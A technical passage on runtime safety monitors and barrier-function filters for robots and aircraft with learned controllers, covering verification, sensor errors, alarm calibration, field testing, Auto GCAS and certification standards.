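Suppose that the condition at a certain gap is v² − v + 0.3 > 0 for speeds between 0 and 1 m/s. The condition holds, since the smallest value of the left side is 0.05, at v = 0.5. A crude lower bound combines the smallest v² and the largest v in the range, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. Because this is negative, it doesn't prove the condition, so the verifier splits the range into smaller pieces and computes a bound for each. The bound for speeds from 0 to 0.25 is 0.05, which proves the condition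 there. Around 0.5, the pieces have to be narrower than 0.05. Most of the computation is therefore spent where the condition only just holds. Li and colleagues use linear bounds, which are tighter, and check tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to barrier functions with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. The barrier condition depends on the slope of h as well as its value, so they derived linear bounds for both. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that checks the original nonlinear conditions. Each row of the table is a different test system.

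| Units in each hidden layer | Time with linear limits | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | n/a |

The method proved all six barrier functions valid on an inexpensive graphics card. Proofs for networks with two layers of 64 units took from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes, so verification time depends at least as much on the system being controlled as on the size of the network. One of the test systems, a cart balancing a pole, has four state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which uses similar splitting to prove stability, notes that the computation required grows rapidly with the number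 of state variables and can eventually make verification impractical.

These verifiers are large programs without a small core like KeYmaera X's. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes that the verifier produce a certificate for each step of its argument. A separate checker could then confirm the certificates with exact fractions, so a bug in the verifier could not lead to a false proof.

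### What the proofs leave out

A correct safety proof can fail to show that the robot is safe. In dL, a run ends when it fails a test, and [program] P concerns only the runs that reach the end of the program. If two tests contradict each other, the controller has no permitted action and no run gets past the tests, so the claim that the robot is safe after each control cycle is trivially true. Feng and colleagues therefore require a separate proof that at least one action is always available. Adding d ≥ 0 to the conditions under which the wall robot's motion continues also makes the safety claim trivially true, because the robot in the model then cannot cross the line, whatever the controller does.

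The theorem also covers only what the model includes. The cars in Prebet and colleagues' model stay in one lane, never reverse and never exceed a known top speed, so the proof does not cover a car that cuts in from the next lane. Their offline check with up to five cars also assumes that each extra car is faster than the one behind it.

These proofs also do not show that the robot will finish its task. dL can also state that at least one run of the program reaches the goal, but proving this would only show that the robot can get there if the network chooses the right actions.

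## When the model, the sensors or the barrier are wrong

A robot with a proved monitor can still crash even when the monitor's code works correctly, because the proof assumes that the sensors report the true state and that the robot moves as the model predicts. Suppose the wall robot is moving at 2 m/s and its distance sensor reads 1.5 metres, but the true gap is 0.9 metres. The monitor computes h = 1.5 − 2²/4 = 0.5, while the true value is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which means the robot can no longer stop in time. If the network proposes full acceleration, the monitor accepts it and brakes only one period later, so the robot crosses the line at about 1.3 m/s.

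If the sensor overstates every gap by the same 0.6 metres, the model monitor that ModelPlex generates won't raise an alarm either. The monitor compares the change in the gap with the change in speed, and subtracting one gap reading from the next cancels the constant offset.

### A margin for bounded errors

If engineers know how large the errors can be, the monitor can assume the worst case. With gap errors of at most e and speed errors of at most s, the smallest h compatible with the readings is

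h_worst = (d_measured − e) − (v_measured + s)²/4

With e = 0.6 and s = 0, the readings above give h_worst = −0.1, so the monitor rejects the acceleration. A monitor that used this margin from the start would have made the robot brake by the time the measured gap reached 1.6 metres, early enough to stop at or before the line.

The induction behind the switching filter still works when the sensor readings are inaccurate. The monitor accepts an action only if h stays non-negative for every state compatible with the readings. Otherwise the robot brakes fully, which leaves the true h unchanged whatever the readings are. A fallback that has to steer needs a stronger proof, because it chooses its steering from the same inaccurate readings. The proof must show that the fallback works from every state compatible with them.

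The margin makes the robot stop farther from the line. With e = 0.6, the robot has to stop when the sensor reads 0.6 metres. It then stands 0.6 metres from the line if the reading is exact, or 1.2 metres away if the sensor understates the gap by 0.6 metres. With errors of at most 5 centimetres and 0.1 m/s, the monitor requires a measured gap of 1.15 metres at 2 m/s instead of 1 metre. The speed error accounts for two thirds of the extra distance, and that part grows with speed.

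For barrier filters, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) divides existing methods into two groups. Some evaluate the barrier condition at the estimated state and add a term that tightens it, while others search for an action that is safe in every state the error allows. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses the error bound to calculate whether the robot stays in the original safe set and, if not, how much larger a set it stays in. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for limited motor power. It proves that the true state is safe as long as the estimate stays in a tightened set, and that a suitable action always exists there.

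These guarantees require a bound on the error. Engineers can often get one for a laser scanner, but a bound is much harder to justify for a neural network that estimates distances from camera images.

### Comparing readings over time

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors with an error of at most Δ. Before the robot runs, engineers prove that the controller is safe for every possible state within Δ of the reading. While it runs, the monitor checks that at least one pair of possible states near the last two readings fits the model. For imprecise motors, it similarly checks whether an acceleration close enough to the command explains the measured motion.

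Comparing only two consecutive readings at a time misses slow drift. Suppose the wall robot is standing still, Δ is 5 centimetres, and the sensor reads 1.50, 1.58 and then 1.66 metres. Two readings of the same gap can differ by up to 10 centimetres, so each consecutive pair passes, even though the first and third readings differ by 16 centimetres. To catch this, Mitsch and Platzer add an estimator that keeps the range of true values compatible with all the readings so far.

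| Reading (m) | Gaps compatible with this reading | Gaps compatible with all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.45 to 1.55 | 1.45 to 1.55 |
| 1.58 | 1.53 to 1.63 | 1.53 to 1.55 |
| 1.66 | 1.61 to 1.71 | none |

No single gap explains all three readings, so the monitor raises an alarm. When the sensor works, the range usually narrows over time, and the controller can use a smaller margin.

The theorem assumes that the sensors never exceed their specified error. A sensor that has measured the gap as 0.6 metres too large since the start violates this assumption, but its readings remain consistent with each other. The robot therefore needs independent information to detect the offset, such as a second sensor or a marker at a known distance.

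### When the world leaves the model

The model can be wrong even when the sensors are accurate, for example because the floor is wet. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The robot may take only actions that are safe in all of them, and the monitor discards a model when the robot's motion contradicts it.

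Suppose the wall robot has one model for a dry floor, with braking at 2 m/s², and one for a wet floor, with braking at 1 m/s². Until one model is ruled out, it must allow 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s. One period of full braking should reduce the speed by 0.2 m/s on the dry floor and by 0.1 m/s on the wet one. If the speed falls by 0.2 m/s, the monitor discards the wet model, and 1 metre is enough from then on. The learner can also run such tests on purpose by favouring safe actions whose results would rule out a model.

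Fulton and Platzer proved that the robot stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the car's response to commands in each episode. Their method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204.

The guarantee is lost if no candidate model is accurate. On ice, where the wall robot might brake at only 0.5 m/s², the first braking test would refute both models. The published algorithm would then permit every action, because there would be no models left to check actions against, so a practical version should stop the robot once every model has been refuted. The robot could also discard the wet model on a dry floor and then drive into a puddle. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when the robot begins a new subtask, but this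 does not help if the robot reaches a puddle partway through a subtask.

### Learning a monitor from recorded runs

For some systems, nobody can write down suitable candidate models. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a model from recorded runs instead. In the main example, an aircraft lands while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor receives only noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions. The method learns an interval for the probability of each change of state, and the monitor reports the highest collision risk that these intervals allow. The intervals stay wide for situations that are rare in the data, so the monitor tends to overestimate the risk there.

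In a task where one robot observes another, a monitor that used single estimates underestimated the risk in almost half of the test runs, while the interval monitor almost never did. Two methods that predicted the risk from observations without a model were less accurate.

With enough data, the interval monitor converges to the best possible monitor, but only if the engineers have chosen the right state variables. When Skurka and colleagues left some variables out of a toy board game, the interval monitor also underestimated some risks. On an airport model with 10,760 states, no method came close to the ideal monitor, and a test with twice as many states did not finish within 12 hours.

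### Calibrating an alarm on successful runs

Many learned monitors output a failure score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. *Conformal prediction* sets this threshold from past runs. Suppose a team records 19 successful runs and uses the highest score in any of them as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, it is no more likely than any of the other 19 to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20.

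*FailureSpot* (2026), a failure detector for vision-language-action models, changes its threshold during the run because its score also varies when the robot is working normally.

This calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it depends on conditions staying the same. *SAFECAST* (2026) points out that developers generally calibrate such thresholds on data from the original conditions, although robots often work in different ones. The detector may also generalise badly. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), one version of a detector identified the type of failure on a real robot with 54.3% accuracy in familiar settings but only 21.7% in unfamiliar ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

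### Betting against a learned barrier

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a learned *barrier certificate* while the robot is running, without calibrating the alarm on earlier runs. The certificate is a function B that must never be negative and must be at least 1 outside the safe set. Its expected value must not rise from one step to the next under the robot's policy. Unlike h, B is small where the robot is safe. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B, so a start at B = 0.05 means a risk of at most 5%.

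A certificate learned from data may be wrong from the beginning, or it may become wrong when a motor wears out. A single rise in B proves little, because B can rise by chance even if the certificate is valid. The monitor therefore accumulates evidence like a gambler who bets on rises. It starts with a capital of M = 1 and updates it after every step:

M_next = M·(1 + λ·(B_next − B))

The monitor fixes the stake λ before it observes B_next, and keeps it between 0 and 1/B so that M cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make M grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.1, the monitor raises an alarm at M = 10, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% per run even though it checks M at every step. An ordinary significance test with a 10% error rate would exceed that rate if the monitor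 repeated it after every step.

The choice of stakes affects how quickly the monitor detects a bad certificate. Suppose B falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and then climbs to 0.5. If the monitor always stakes the maximum, M equals the current B divided by its starting value, so it ends at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If the monitor staked nothing during the fall and the maximum afterwards, M would end at 0.5/0.05 = 10, enough for an alarm.

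Cao and colleagues approximate this strategy by betting only when the recent changes in B add up to a rise. They tested it with α = 5% on two simulated systems whose certificates they had shown to be invalid. The alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states on one system and 78% on the other. When they always bet the maximum, those shares were 18% and 24%.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by the vision-language-action model π0.5. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a bottle on a rack, and a run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the commanded direction by 90 to 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. After an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints. Of 180 runs with a fault, the arm left the workspace in 83 without this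 stop and in 19 with it.

To get this result, they lowered the alarm threshold early in the run, which weakens the guarantee by raising their theorem's bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The table compares this setting with two others.

| Alarm threshold for M | Bound on false alarms | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | n/a | n/a | 46.1% |
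| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 76.1% | 10.6% |
| Constant at 10 | 10% | 72.8% | 22.2% |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

None of the thresholds caused a false alarm in the 30 fault-free runs, but a false-alarm rate of a few percent could easily produce none in so few runs.

Some faults were too fast for the monitor. In the drawer task with the stronger push and the bowl task with the two largest rotations, the arm often left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (just under two seconds), before M had grown enough to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold would help but would also allow more false alarms. Sudden faults therefore need a filter that checks each action, while this monitor is better suited to detecting that the filter's barrier no longer matches the robot.

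An alarm is evidence against the certificate, but the robot may not be in danger. With the weaker push, none of the 30 runs left the workspace, but half raised an alarm, and the stop reduced completed tasks from 12 to 10. Stopping also does not fix the fault, and only 10 of the 180 runs across all faults completed the task with the stop. Cao and colleagues then used a few recorded runs to re-estimate how the arm responds to commands, and corrected the commands accordingly. With this correction, 101 runs completed the task and one left the workspace.

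The barrier in this experiment used 134 values from the simulator's state, including the exact positions of the objects. If these values were estimated from camera images, a perception error could also raise B. Cao and colleagues leave systems with incomplete observations to future work.

### Constraints that come from a camera

When a robot follows spoken or written instructions in a kitchen, no engineer enters the position of every glass, so its safety filter has to get the constraints from images. For example, Huang and colleagues used a barrier in their InteR-VLA experiments that depends on the distance to the perceived obstacle. The filter can fail if the perception system identifies the wrong object or gets the obstacle's position or shape wrong.

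*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter of this kind that works without retraining the policy. At the start of a run, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it in the images, and the system uses depth measurements to place an ellipsoid around it. Five other ellipsoids cover the arm's gripper, wrist and forearm, and a barrier filter corrects commands that would bring them too close to the hazard. A tracker updates the hazard's position every five control steps, or quarter of a second. Hazards in the tests moved at 5 centimetres per second, so they travelled 1.25 centimetres between updates.

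In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

The barrier conditions would rule out collisions between the modelled shapes if the hazard stood still, the measurements were exact and the optimisation always had a solution. Agarwal explains which of these assumptions fail on the robot and treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. If the optimisation has no solution, the software sends the policy's original command, much as Rahmadiansah's drone filter did.

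Another filter for these models, in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), corrects a whole sequence of actions before the robot starts it, so it cannot respond if the obstacle moves during the sequence. For a comparison involving moving obstacles, *VLA-Stem* (2026) gave a barrier filter the true obstacle positions from the simulator, so the filter's results do not include the effect of perception errors.

Those errors can matter even at a few millimetres. The filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) simulated the policy's proposed actions half a second ahead in an exact copy of the scene. If the simulation predicted a violation, such as pushing the wrong object by more than 5 millimetres, the filter compared 15 alternatives from the same policy. If all of them were unsafe, it also tried two short lifting motions. With exact positions, the filter raised the share of safe runs for the π0.5 policy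 from 70.5% to 94.0% on the LIBERO-10 task set.

Bolla then added random errors to the object positions. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 34% of the safety gain on LIBERO-10 and 70% on another set of tasks, LIBERO-Spatial.

Choosing a safe action needed more precision than recognising a dangerous one. On LIBERO-Spatial, with a median position error of 2.35 millimetres, the filter still recognised most unsafe proposals. But when a safe alternative existed, it chose one only 61% of the time, compared with 100% when given exact positions and 28% when choosing at random. Similarly, learned predictors could recognise dangerous situations but were barely better than chance at ranking the actions available in a given situation. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a model can select safe actions.

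The median error can also be misleading. One image-based estimator had a median error of 0.56 millimetres for objects the robot was not supposed to touch, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 millimetres. With this estimator, the filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of its safety gain than it did with bell-curve errors of a similar median. All these tests were in simulation, and the filter was far too slow for a real robot. When it had to compare alternatives, it took 5 to 8 seconds to choose a quarter of a second of motion.

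The fallback can also fail because of limited perception. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a shield reduced crashes from 27 to 11 over 36 drone missions, but 10 of those 11 happened while the shield was flying the drone. In all eight crashes with a measurable direction of motion, the drone was moving in a direction outside its camera's field of view. A drone that backs away from a visible obstacle can hit one that its camera cannot see. A revised shield reduced crashes only slightly further, to 9, but only two of its seven collisions involved motion outside the field of view.

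Stopping is not always safe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the example of a robot that brakes abruptly and spills a hot drink. In such cases, the right fallback depends on what the robot is carrying, so the robot has to perceive that correctly too.

### Falsified sensor data

Someone who can tamper with a sensor can make its error as large as they like, so a margin for ordinary errors is not enough. The monitor accepts dangerous actions if the falsified readings overstate the wall robot's gap, and stops the robot unnecessarily if they understate it. Checking the readings against the model catches crude tampering, but not false readings that change exactly as the model predicts.

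According to *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), most defences first reconstruct the true state from the sensors and then apply an ordinary safety filter to it. This requires redundant sensors. Suppose the wall robot has three distance sensors, at most one of which is compromised, and they read 1.20, 1.22 and 1.80 metres. The middle reading either comes from an uncompromised sensor or lies between two uncompromised readings, so the monitor can use 1.22 metres with the usual error margin.

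If two of the three sensors could be compromised, the middle reading is no longer reliable. The monitor can still use the smallest reading, which cannot exceed that of the uncompromised sensor. This prevents a crash but lets an attacker stop the robot by falsifying a single reading.

Reconstructing the state is harder when the sensors measure different quantities and the software has to combine their readings using the equations of motion. The 2025 method does this efficiently enough to run during operation, but only for linear systems. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the approach to a drone with nonlinear motion and tests it against falsified sensor data in simulation and on a real aircraft.

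## Testing the monitor on the robot and judging it fit for use

A safety proof for the monitor covers only the model, so a team still has to test the monitor on the robot. Counting violations is not enough, because a robot can avoid them all by staying at its charging station and doing no work.

### What to measure

If the wall robot makes 100 trips without crossing the line, the network may have driven safely on its own, the monitor may have prevented several crashes, or the robot may have spent most of its time standing still. Telling these cases apart takes several measurements.

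| Measurement | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|
| Violations | A robot that hardly moves has none |
| Intervention rate | Zero can mean a careful policy or a monitor that has stopped working |
| Task success with and without the filter | A policy can finish its task and still hit things on the way |
| Missed interventions | A filter that always brakes misses nothing |
| Needless interventions | A filter that never brakes has none |
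| Longest computing time | The average can be low while some steps miss the deadline |
| Time and distance to a safe stop | A result from a dry floor does not apply to a wet one |

An intervention is needless if the robot could have carried out the proposed action and still stopped in time. An intervention is missed if the monitor accepts an action after which the robot can no longer stop in time. In simulation, a program can count both by computing the true h that would follow each proposed action.

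Needless interventions easily outnumber useful ones, because dangerous proposals are usually rare. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of the safe ones. In 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving, it makes one useful intervention and about ten needless ones. The acceptable number of needless interventions depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors, which must almost never miss a person but may reopen for no reason, with a fighter jet, where a needless manoeuvre can ruin the mission.

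A monitor can also check commands well but miss problems that arise while the robot carries them out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervision layer in 1,000 simulated trials. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began, but when conditions changed during an action, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases.

Even the 99th percentile is too lenient for computing time, because at ten decisions per second, one of the slowest 1% occurs every ten seconds on average. The stopping test should start when the hazard appears, not when the computer sends the brake command. The wall robot needs 1 metre to brake from 2 m/s, but if the sensor, computer and brakes together add a delay of 0.15 seconds, it travels another 0.3 metres before it starts braking.

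### Why the monitor's own log is not enough

A faulty distance sensor gives wrong readings to both the monitor and the log, so the team needs to measure what happened separately, for example with an overhead camera or a contact switch on the wall.

The log can also be misleading when every sensor works. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for trying out control software. One test limited the load on the aircraft to between 0.2 and 4 g. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The filter's model treated the aircraft's response as a simple delay with no overshoot, but the real response was more complicated.

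Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and report these overshoots as minor violations. A log of commands alone would have shown no violations. They suggest setting the command limit slightly below the real one or including a better model of how the robot responds to commands.

### What a run of clean trials proves

If the true violation rate is p per trial, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

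(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 independent trials without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 1 in 1,000 trials. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a team would still see 3,000 clean trials about 5% of the time. One violation in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

The trials have to be independent. The wall robot makes 3,000 control decisions in a five-minute run, but they count as one trial. Repeating that run 3,000 times from the same position adds little, because the robot faces the same situation each time. The trials also have to resemble normal use, and a new version of the network or the brakes may invalidate the old count.

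Testing alone cannot confirm very low failure rates. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's requirement that the most serious failures have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A proof is therefore useful even when it covers only a model. Engineers can then use tests for the easier task of looking for places where the robot differs from the model.

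Random trials are an inefficient way to test the monitor, as the crash-free runs of Prebet and colleagues' second driving network showed. A test team learns more by starting the robot near the edge of the safe set and deliberately giving the monitor bad commands.

### Testing a learned predictor together with a filter

When a system puts a learned predictor in front of the filter, a test has to show what each part contributes. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies such a system to a simulated robot arm. At each step, the system generates 16 short action sequences, and a neural network estimates how far each would advance the task and how likely it is to cause a collision. A shield with no learned parameters removes every sequence that fails any of eight checks, one of which is whether the arm could still stop safely afterwards. The arm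 then starts the best-ranked sequence that remains. If none remains, it stops, backs up, plans again or asks a person for help.

They ran 600 episodes with each combination of parts:

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human help | Sequences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Policy and simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 17% | 9% |
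| Policy and full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| Learned ranking and full shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Random choice and full shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 29% | 15% |

Adding the full shield to the policy cut collisions from 18% to 4% but left the arm stuck more often. Adding the ranking as well raised success from 55% to 62% and nearly halved the stuck episodes, while the further drop in collisions is small enough to be chance. The collision rate has to be read with the other columns because random choice behind the shield (last row) caused fewer collisions than learned ranking without a shield, but finished only 31% of the tasks.

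Zhong and colleagues wanted the combination to succeed more often than either of its parts. Its lead over the shield alone was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.014), but its 3-point lead over ranking alone was not (p ≈ 0.29), as they acknowledge. The difference in collisions, 3% against 9%, is clear at this sample size. The shield did not prevent every collision. It guarantees only that an action passes its checks, which rely on a model of the arm and an estimate of the free space.

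They also measured whether the network's risk estimates were *calibrated*. In a calibrated predictor, about 30% of the actions with an estimated risk of 30% lead to a collision. A special term in training reduced the average calibration error from 0.14 to 0.04 but hardly changed how well the network ranked risky actions above harmless ones. Measuring only the ranking would therefore have missed the improvement, which matters when someone sets a rule such as "reject anything above 10%".

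Their main figure for the predictor is less useful. They report that it misses 14% of collisions at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of them on other data. Missing 14% instead of the expected 10% would be unremarkable, but the same column lists a miss rate of 88% for a random predictor. With a threshold chosen this way, a random predictor should also miss only about 10%, so the reported miss rates cannot match their description.

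The shield took 14 milliseconds per decision on the robot's computer. The whole decision, including the ranking, took 590 milliseconds at the median and 870 at the 99th percentile. The ranking runs in the background, so a late ranking makes the choice of action worse but doesn't delay the safety check. Zhong and colleagues have not tried the system on a real robot.

### From recordings to normal operation

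A sensible order of tests starts where mistakes cost nothing.

In a replay test, the team feeds recorded sensor data and commands to the monitor while the robot stands still. This exposes wrong units, missed deadlines and needless interventions. It cannot show whether an intervention works, because the recorded data do not change in response.

**Simulation with injected faults.** The simulated robot responds to the monitor, so the team can break one thing at a time. It should write down the expected result beforehand. For the wall robot, a short list might be:

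| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Network always proposes +1 m/s² | Robot stops before the line |
| Distance reading freezes while the robot moves | Monitor notices the contradiction and brakes |
| Monitor program stops | Brakes engage by themselves |
| Brakes work at half strength | Model monitor raises an alarm; team records any overrun |

The tests should also cover faults in the learned component. For example, the tests of an aircraft collision avoidance monitor described in Cofer (2023) included an intentionally defective neural network.

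In the first hardware tests, the wall robot can drive at 0.5 m/s towards a line on the floor with clear space beyond it. At that speed it has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 2 m/s. The team then raises the speed in steps, because slow tests reveal little about wheel slip or hot brakes at full speed.

The X-62A flights followed this pattern. Singletary and colleagues put the "ground" at 18,700 feet, so a failure would have cost the aircraft some altitude and nothing more. They began with load limits, went on to altitude limits and a virtual fence, and then combined all three. The pilot repeatedly tried to break through the limits. Their filter neither switches nor projects. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

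u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·h)

Here h is the smallest safety margin in a simulation of the backup turn, and β sets how late the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally, while at h = 0 the backup has full control.

The flights showed two faults in the filter that counting violations would not have revealed. It began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team had decided that the pilot should keep some control there.

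The robot starts normal operation in a restricted area, with someone able to stop it. The team decides in advance which results will end the trial and keeps recording all the measurements. If a change to the robot, its load or its surroundings affects the model, the team returns the monitor to an earlier stage of testing.

### A monitor in service: ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the system that saved the unconscious F-16 student pilot. It supervises human pilots rather than learned controllers, but it is one of the best-documented monitors of this kind.

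The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, and the pilot can override it at any time.

Shapiro's Air Force article *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, with no failures. If these had been independent samples of real emergencies, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 560. But the tests were planned, so they are better evidence about the recovery manoeuvre than about emergencies the testers did not anticipate.

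Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. It also says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths.

A count of saves leaves out flying hours, needless recoveries and the crashes that the system failed to prevent. According to Shapiro, the Air Force stopped the Auto GCAS programme in the 1990s because of accident data with a similar gap. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data gave accident totals without flying hours. When he added the hours, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or could not react at all.

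### How the designers limited needless recoveries

The F-16 had six earlier systems that only warned the pilot. Amy Burns, an Air Force programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these systems had not changed the accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

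To make "do not interfere" measurable, the engineers defined the *time available* as the time left before a recovery must start, where a recovery started at the last moment would just scrape the ground. Similarly, the wall robot at d = 1.5 and v = 2 has h = 0.5 metres to spare, so at constant speed it must brake within 0.25 seconds.

In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The engineers used these results to set the limit for nuisance recoveries at 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

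Not all of this carries over to a robot with a learned policy. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if one of its supporting subsystems has failed, which makes sense because a pilot is normally there to fly. A robot without an operator should stop instead. The 1.5-second limit is based on what alert pilots do, and there is no such standard for a neural network. Designers have to compare the monitor's interventions with the true safe set, or measure how much they reduce task success.

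### Learned controllers under a monitor

For learned controllers, the public record consists mostly of demonstrations. Collins Aerospace and its partners added a monitor to a Boeing system in which a neural network helps steer an aircraft along the taxiway. They simulated a defect in the learned component and showed the monitor intervening. NASA flew small drones with a monitor that ran independently of the uncertified autopilot and could trigger an emergency response automatically or through the pilot (Ancel, 2024).

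The X-62A has also flown with machine-learning software. The laboratory's announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes testing that moves from a digital environment to the X-62A and finally to uncrewed aircraft. A human pilot flew the 14 flight tests of the barrier filter, so they do not show how the filter would work with a neural network, which might keep commanding the aircraft toward a limit for much longer than a person would.

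### What standards and law accept

The aviation standard closest to this architecture is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It replaced a 2017 edition, and ASTM lists it as active. The committee wrote it mainly for drones.

It explicitly allows machine learning in what it calls the "complex function", the part not developed to normal aviation standards. The other parts are the safety monitor, the switch, the recovery function and an input manager that checks incoming data. These must be *assured*, meaning that there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines how much evidence each needs. A team may then update the learned part after certification with much less repeated work.

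The input manager matters for robots that rely on cameras because, under ASTM's definitions, the monitor may not directly use data from an unassured source. If a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle, the input manager has to check the estimate before the monitor uses it, for example against independent measurements and known laws of motion. Adding a monitor to a learned policy therefore does not make it acceptable for the monitor itself to rely on unchecked learned perception.

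The standard describes a route to approval but does not grant it. When the committee wrote it, authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. The ordinary route is hard for a neural network because nothing in its code can be traced back to a written requirement, as Collins Aerospace explained in *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes neural controllers as difficult or impossible to certify under US military airworthiness criteria, and works out how a safety filter could support the case for certification.

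ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in Part 1 and complete installations in Part 2. The new edition gives more detailed requirements for *safety functions* such as emergency stops and speed limits. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for these functions, grades them from level a to level e. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing alone would take three million hours to show this, so manufacturers rely on known component failure rates, redundant hardware and a controlled software process.

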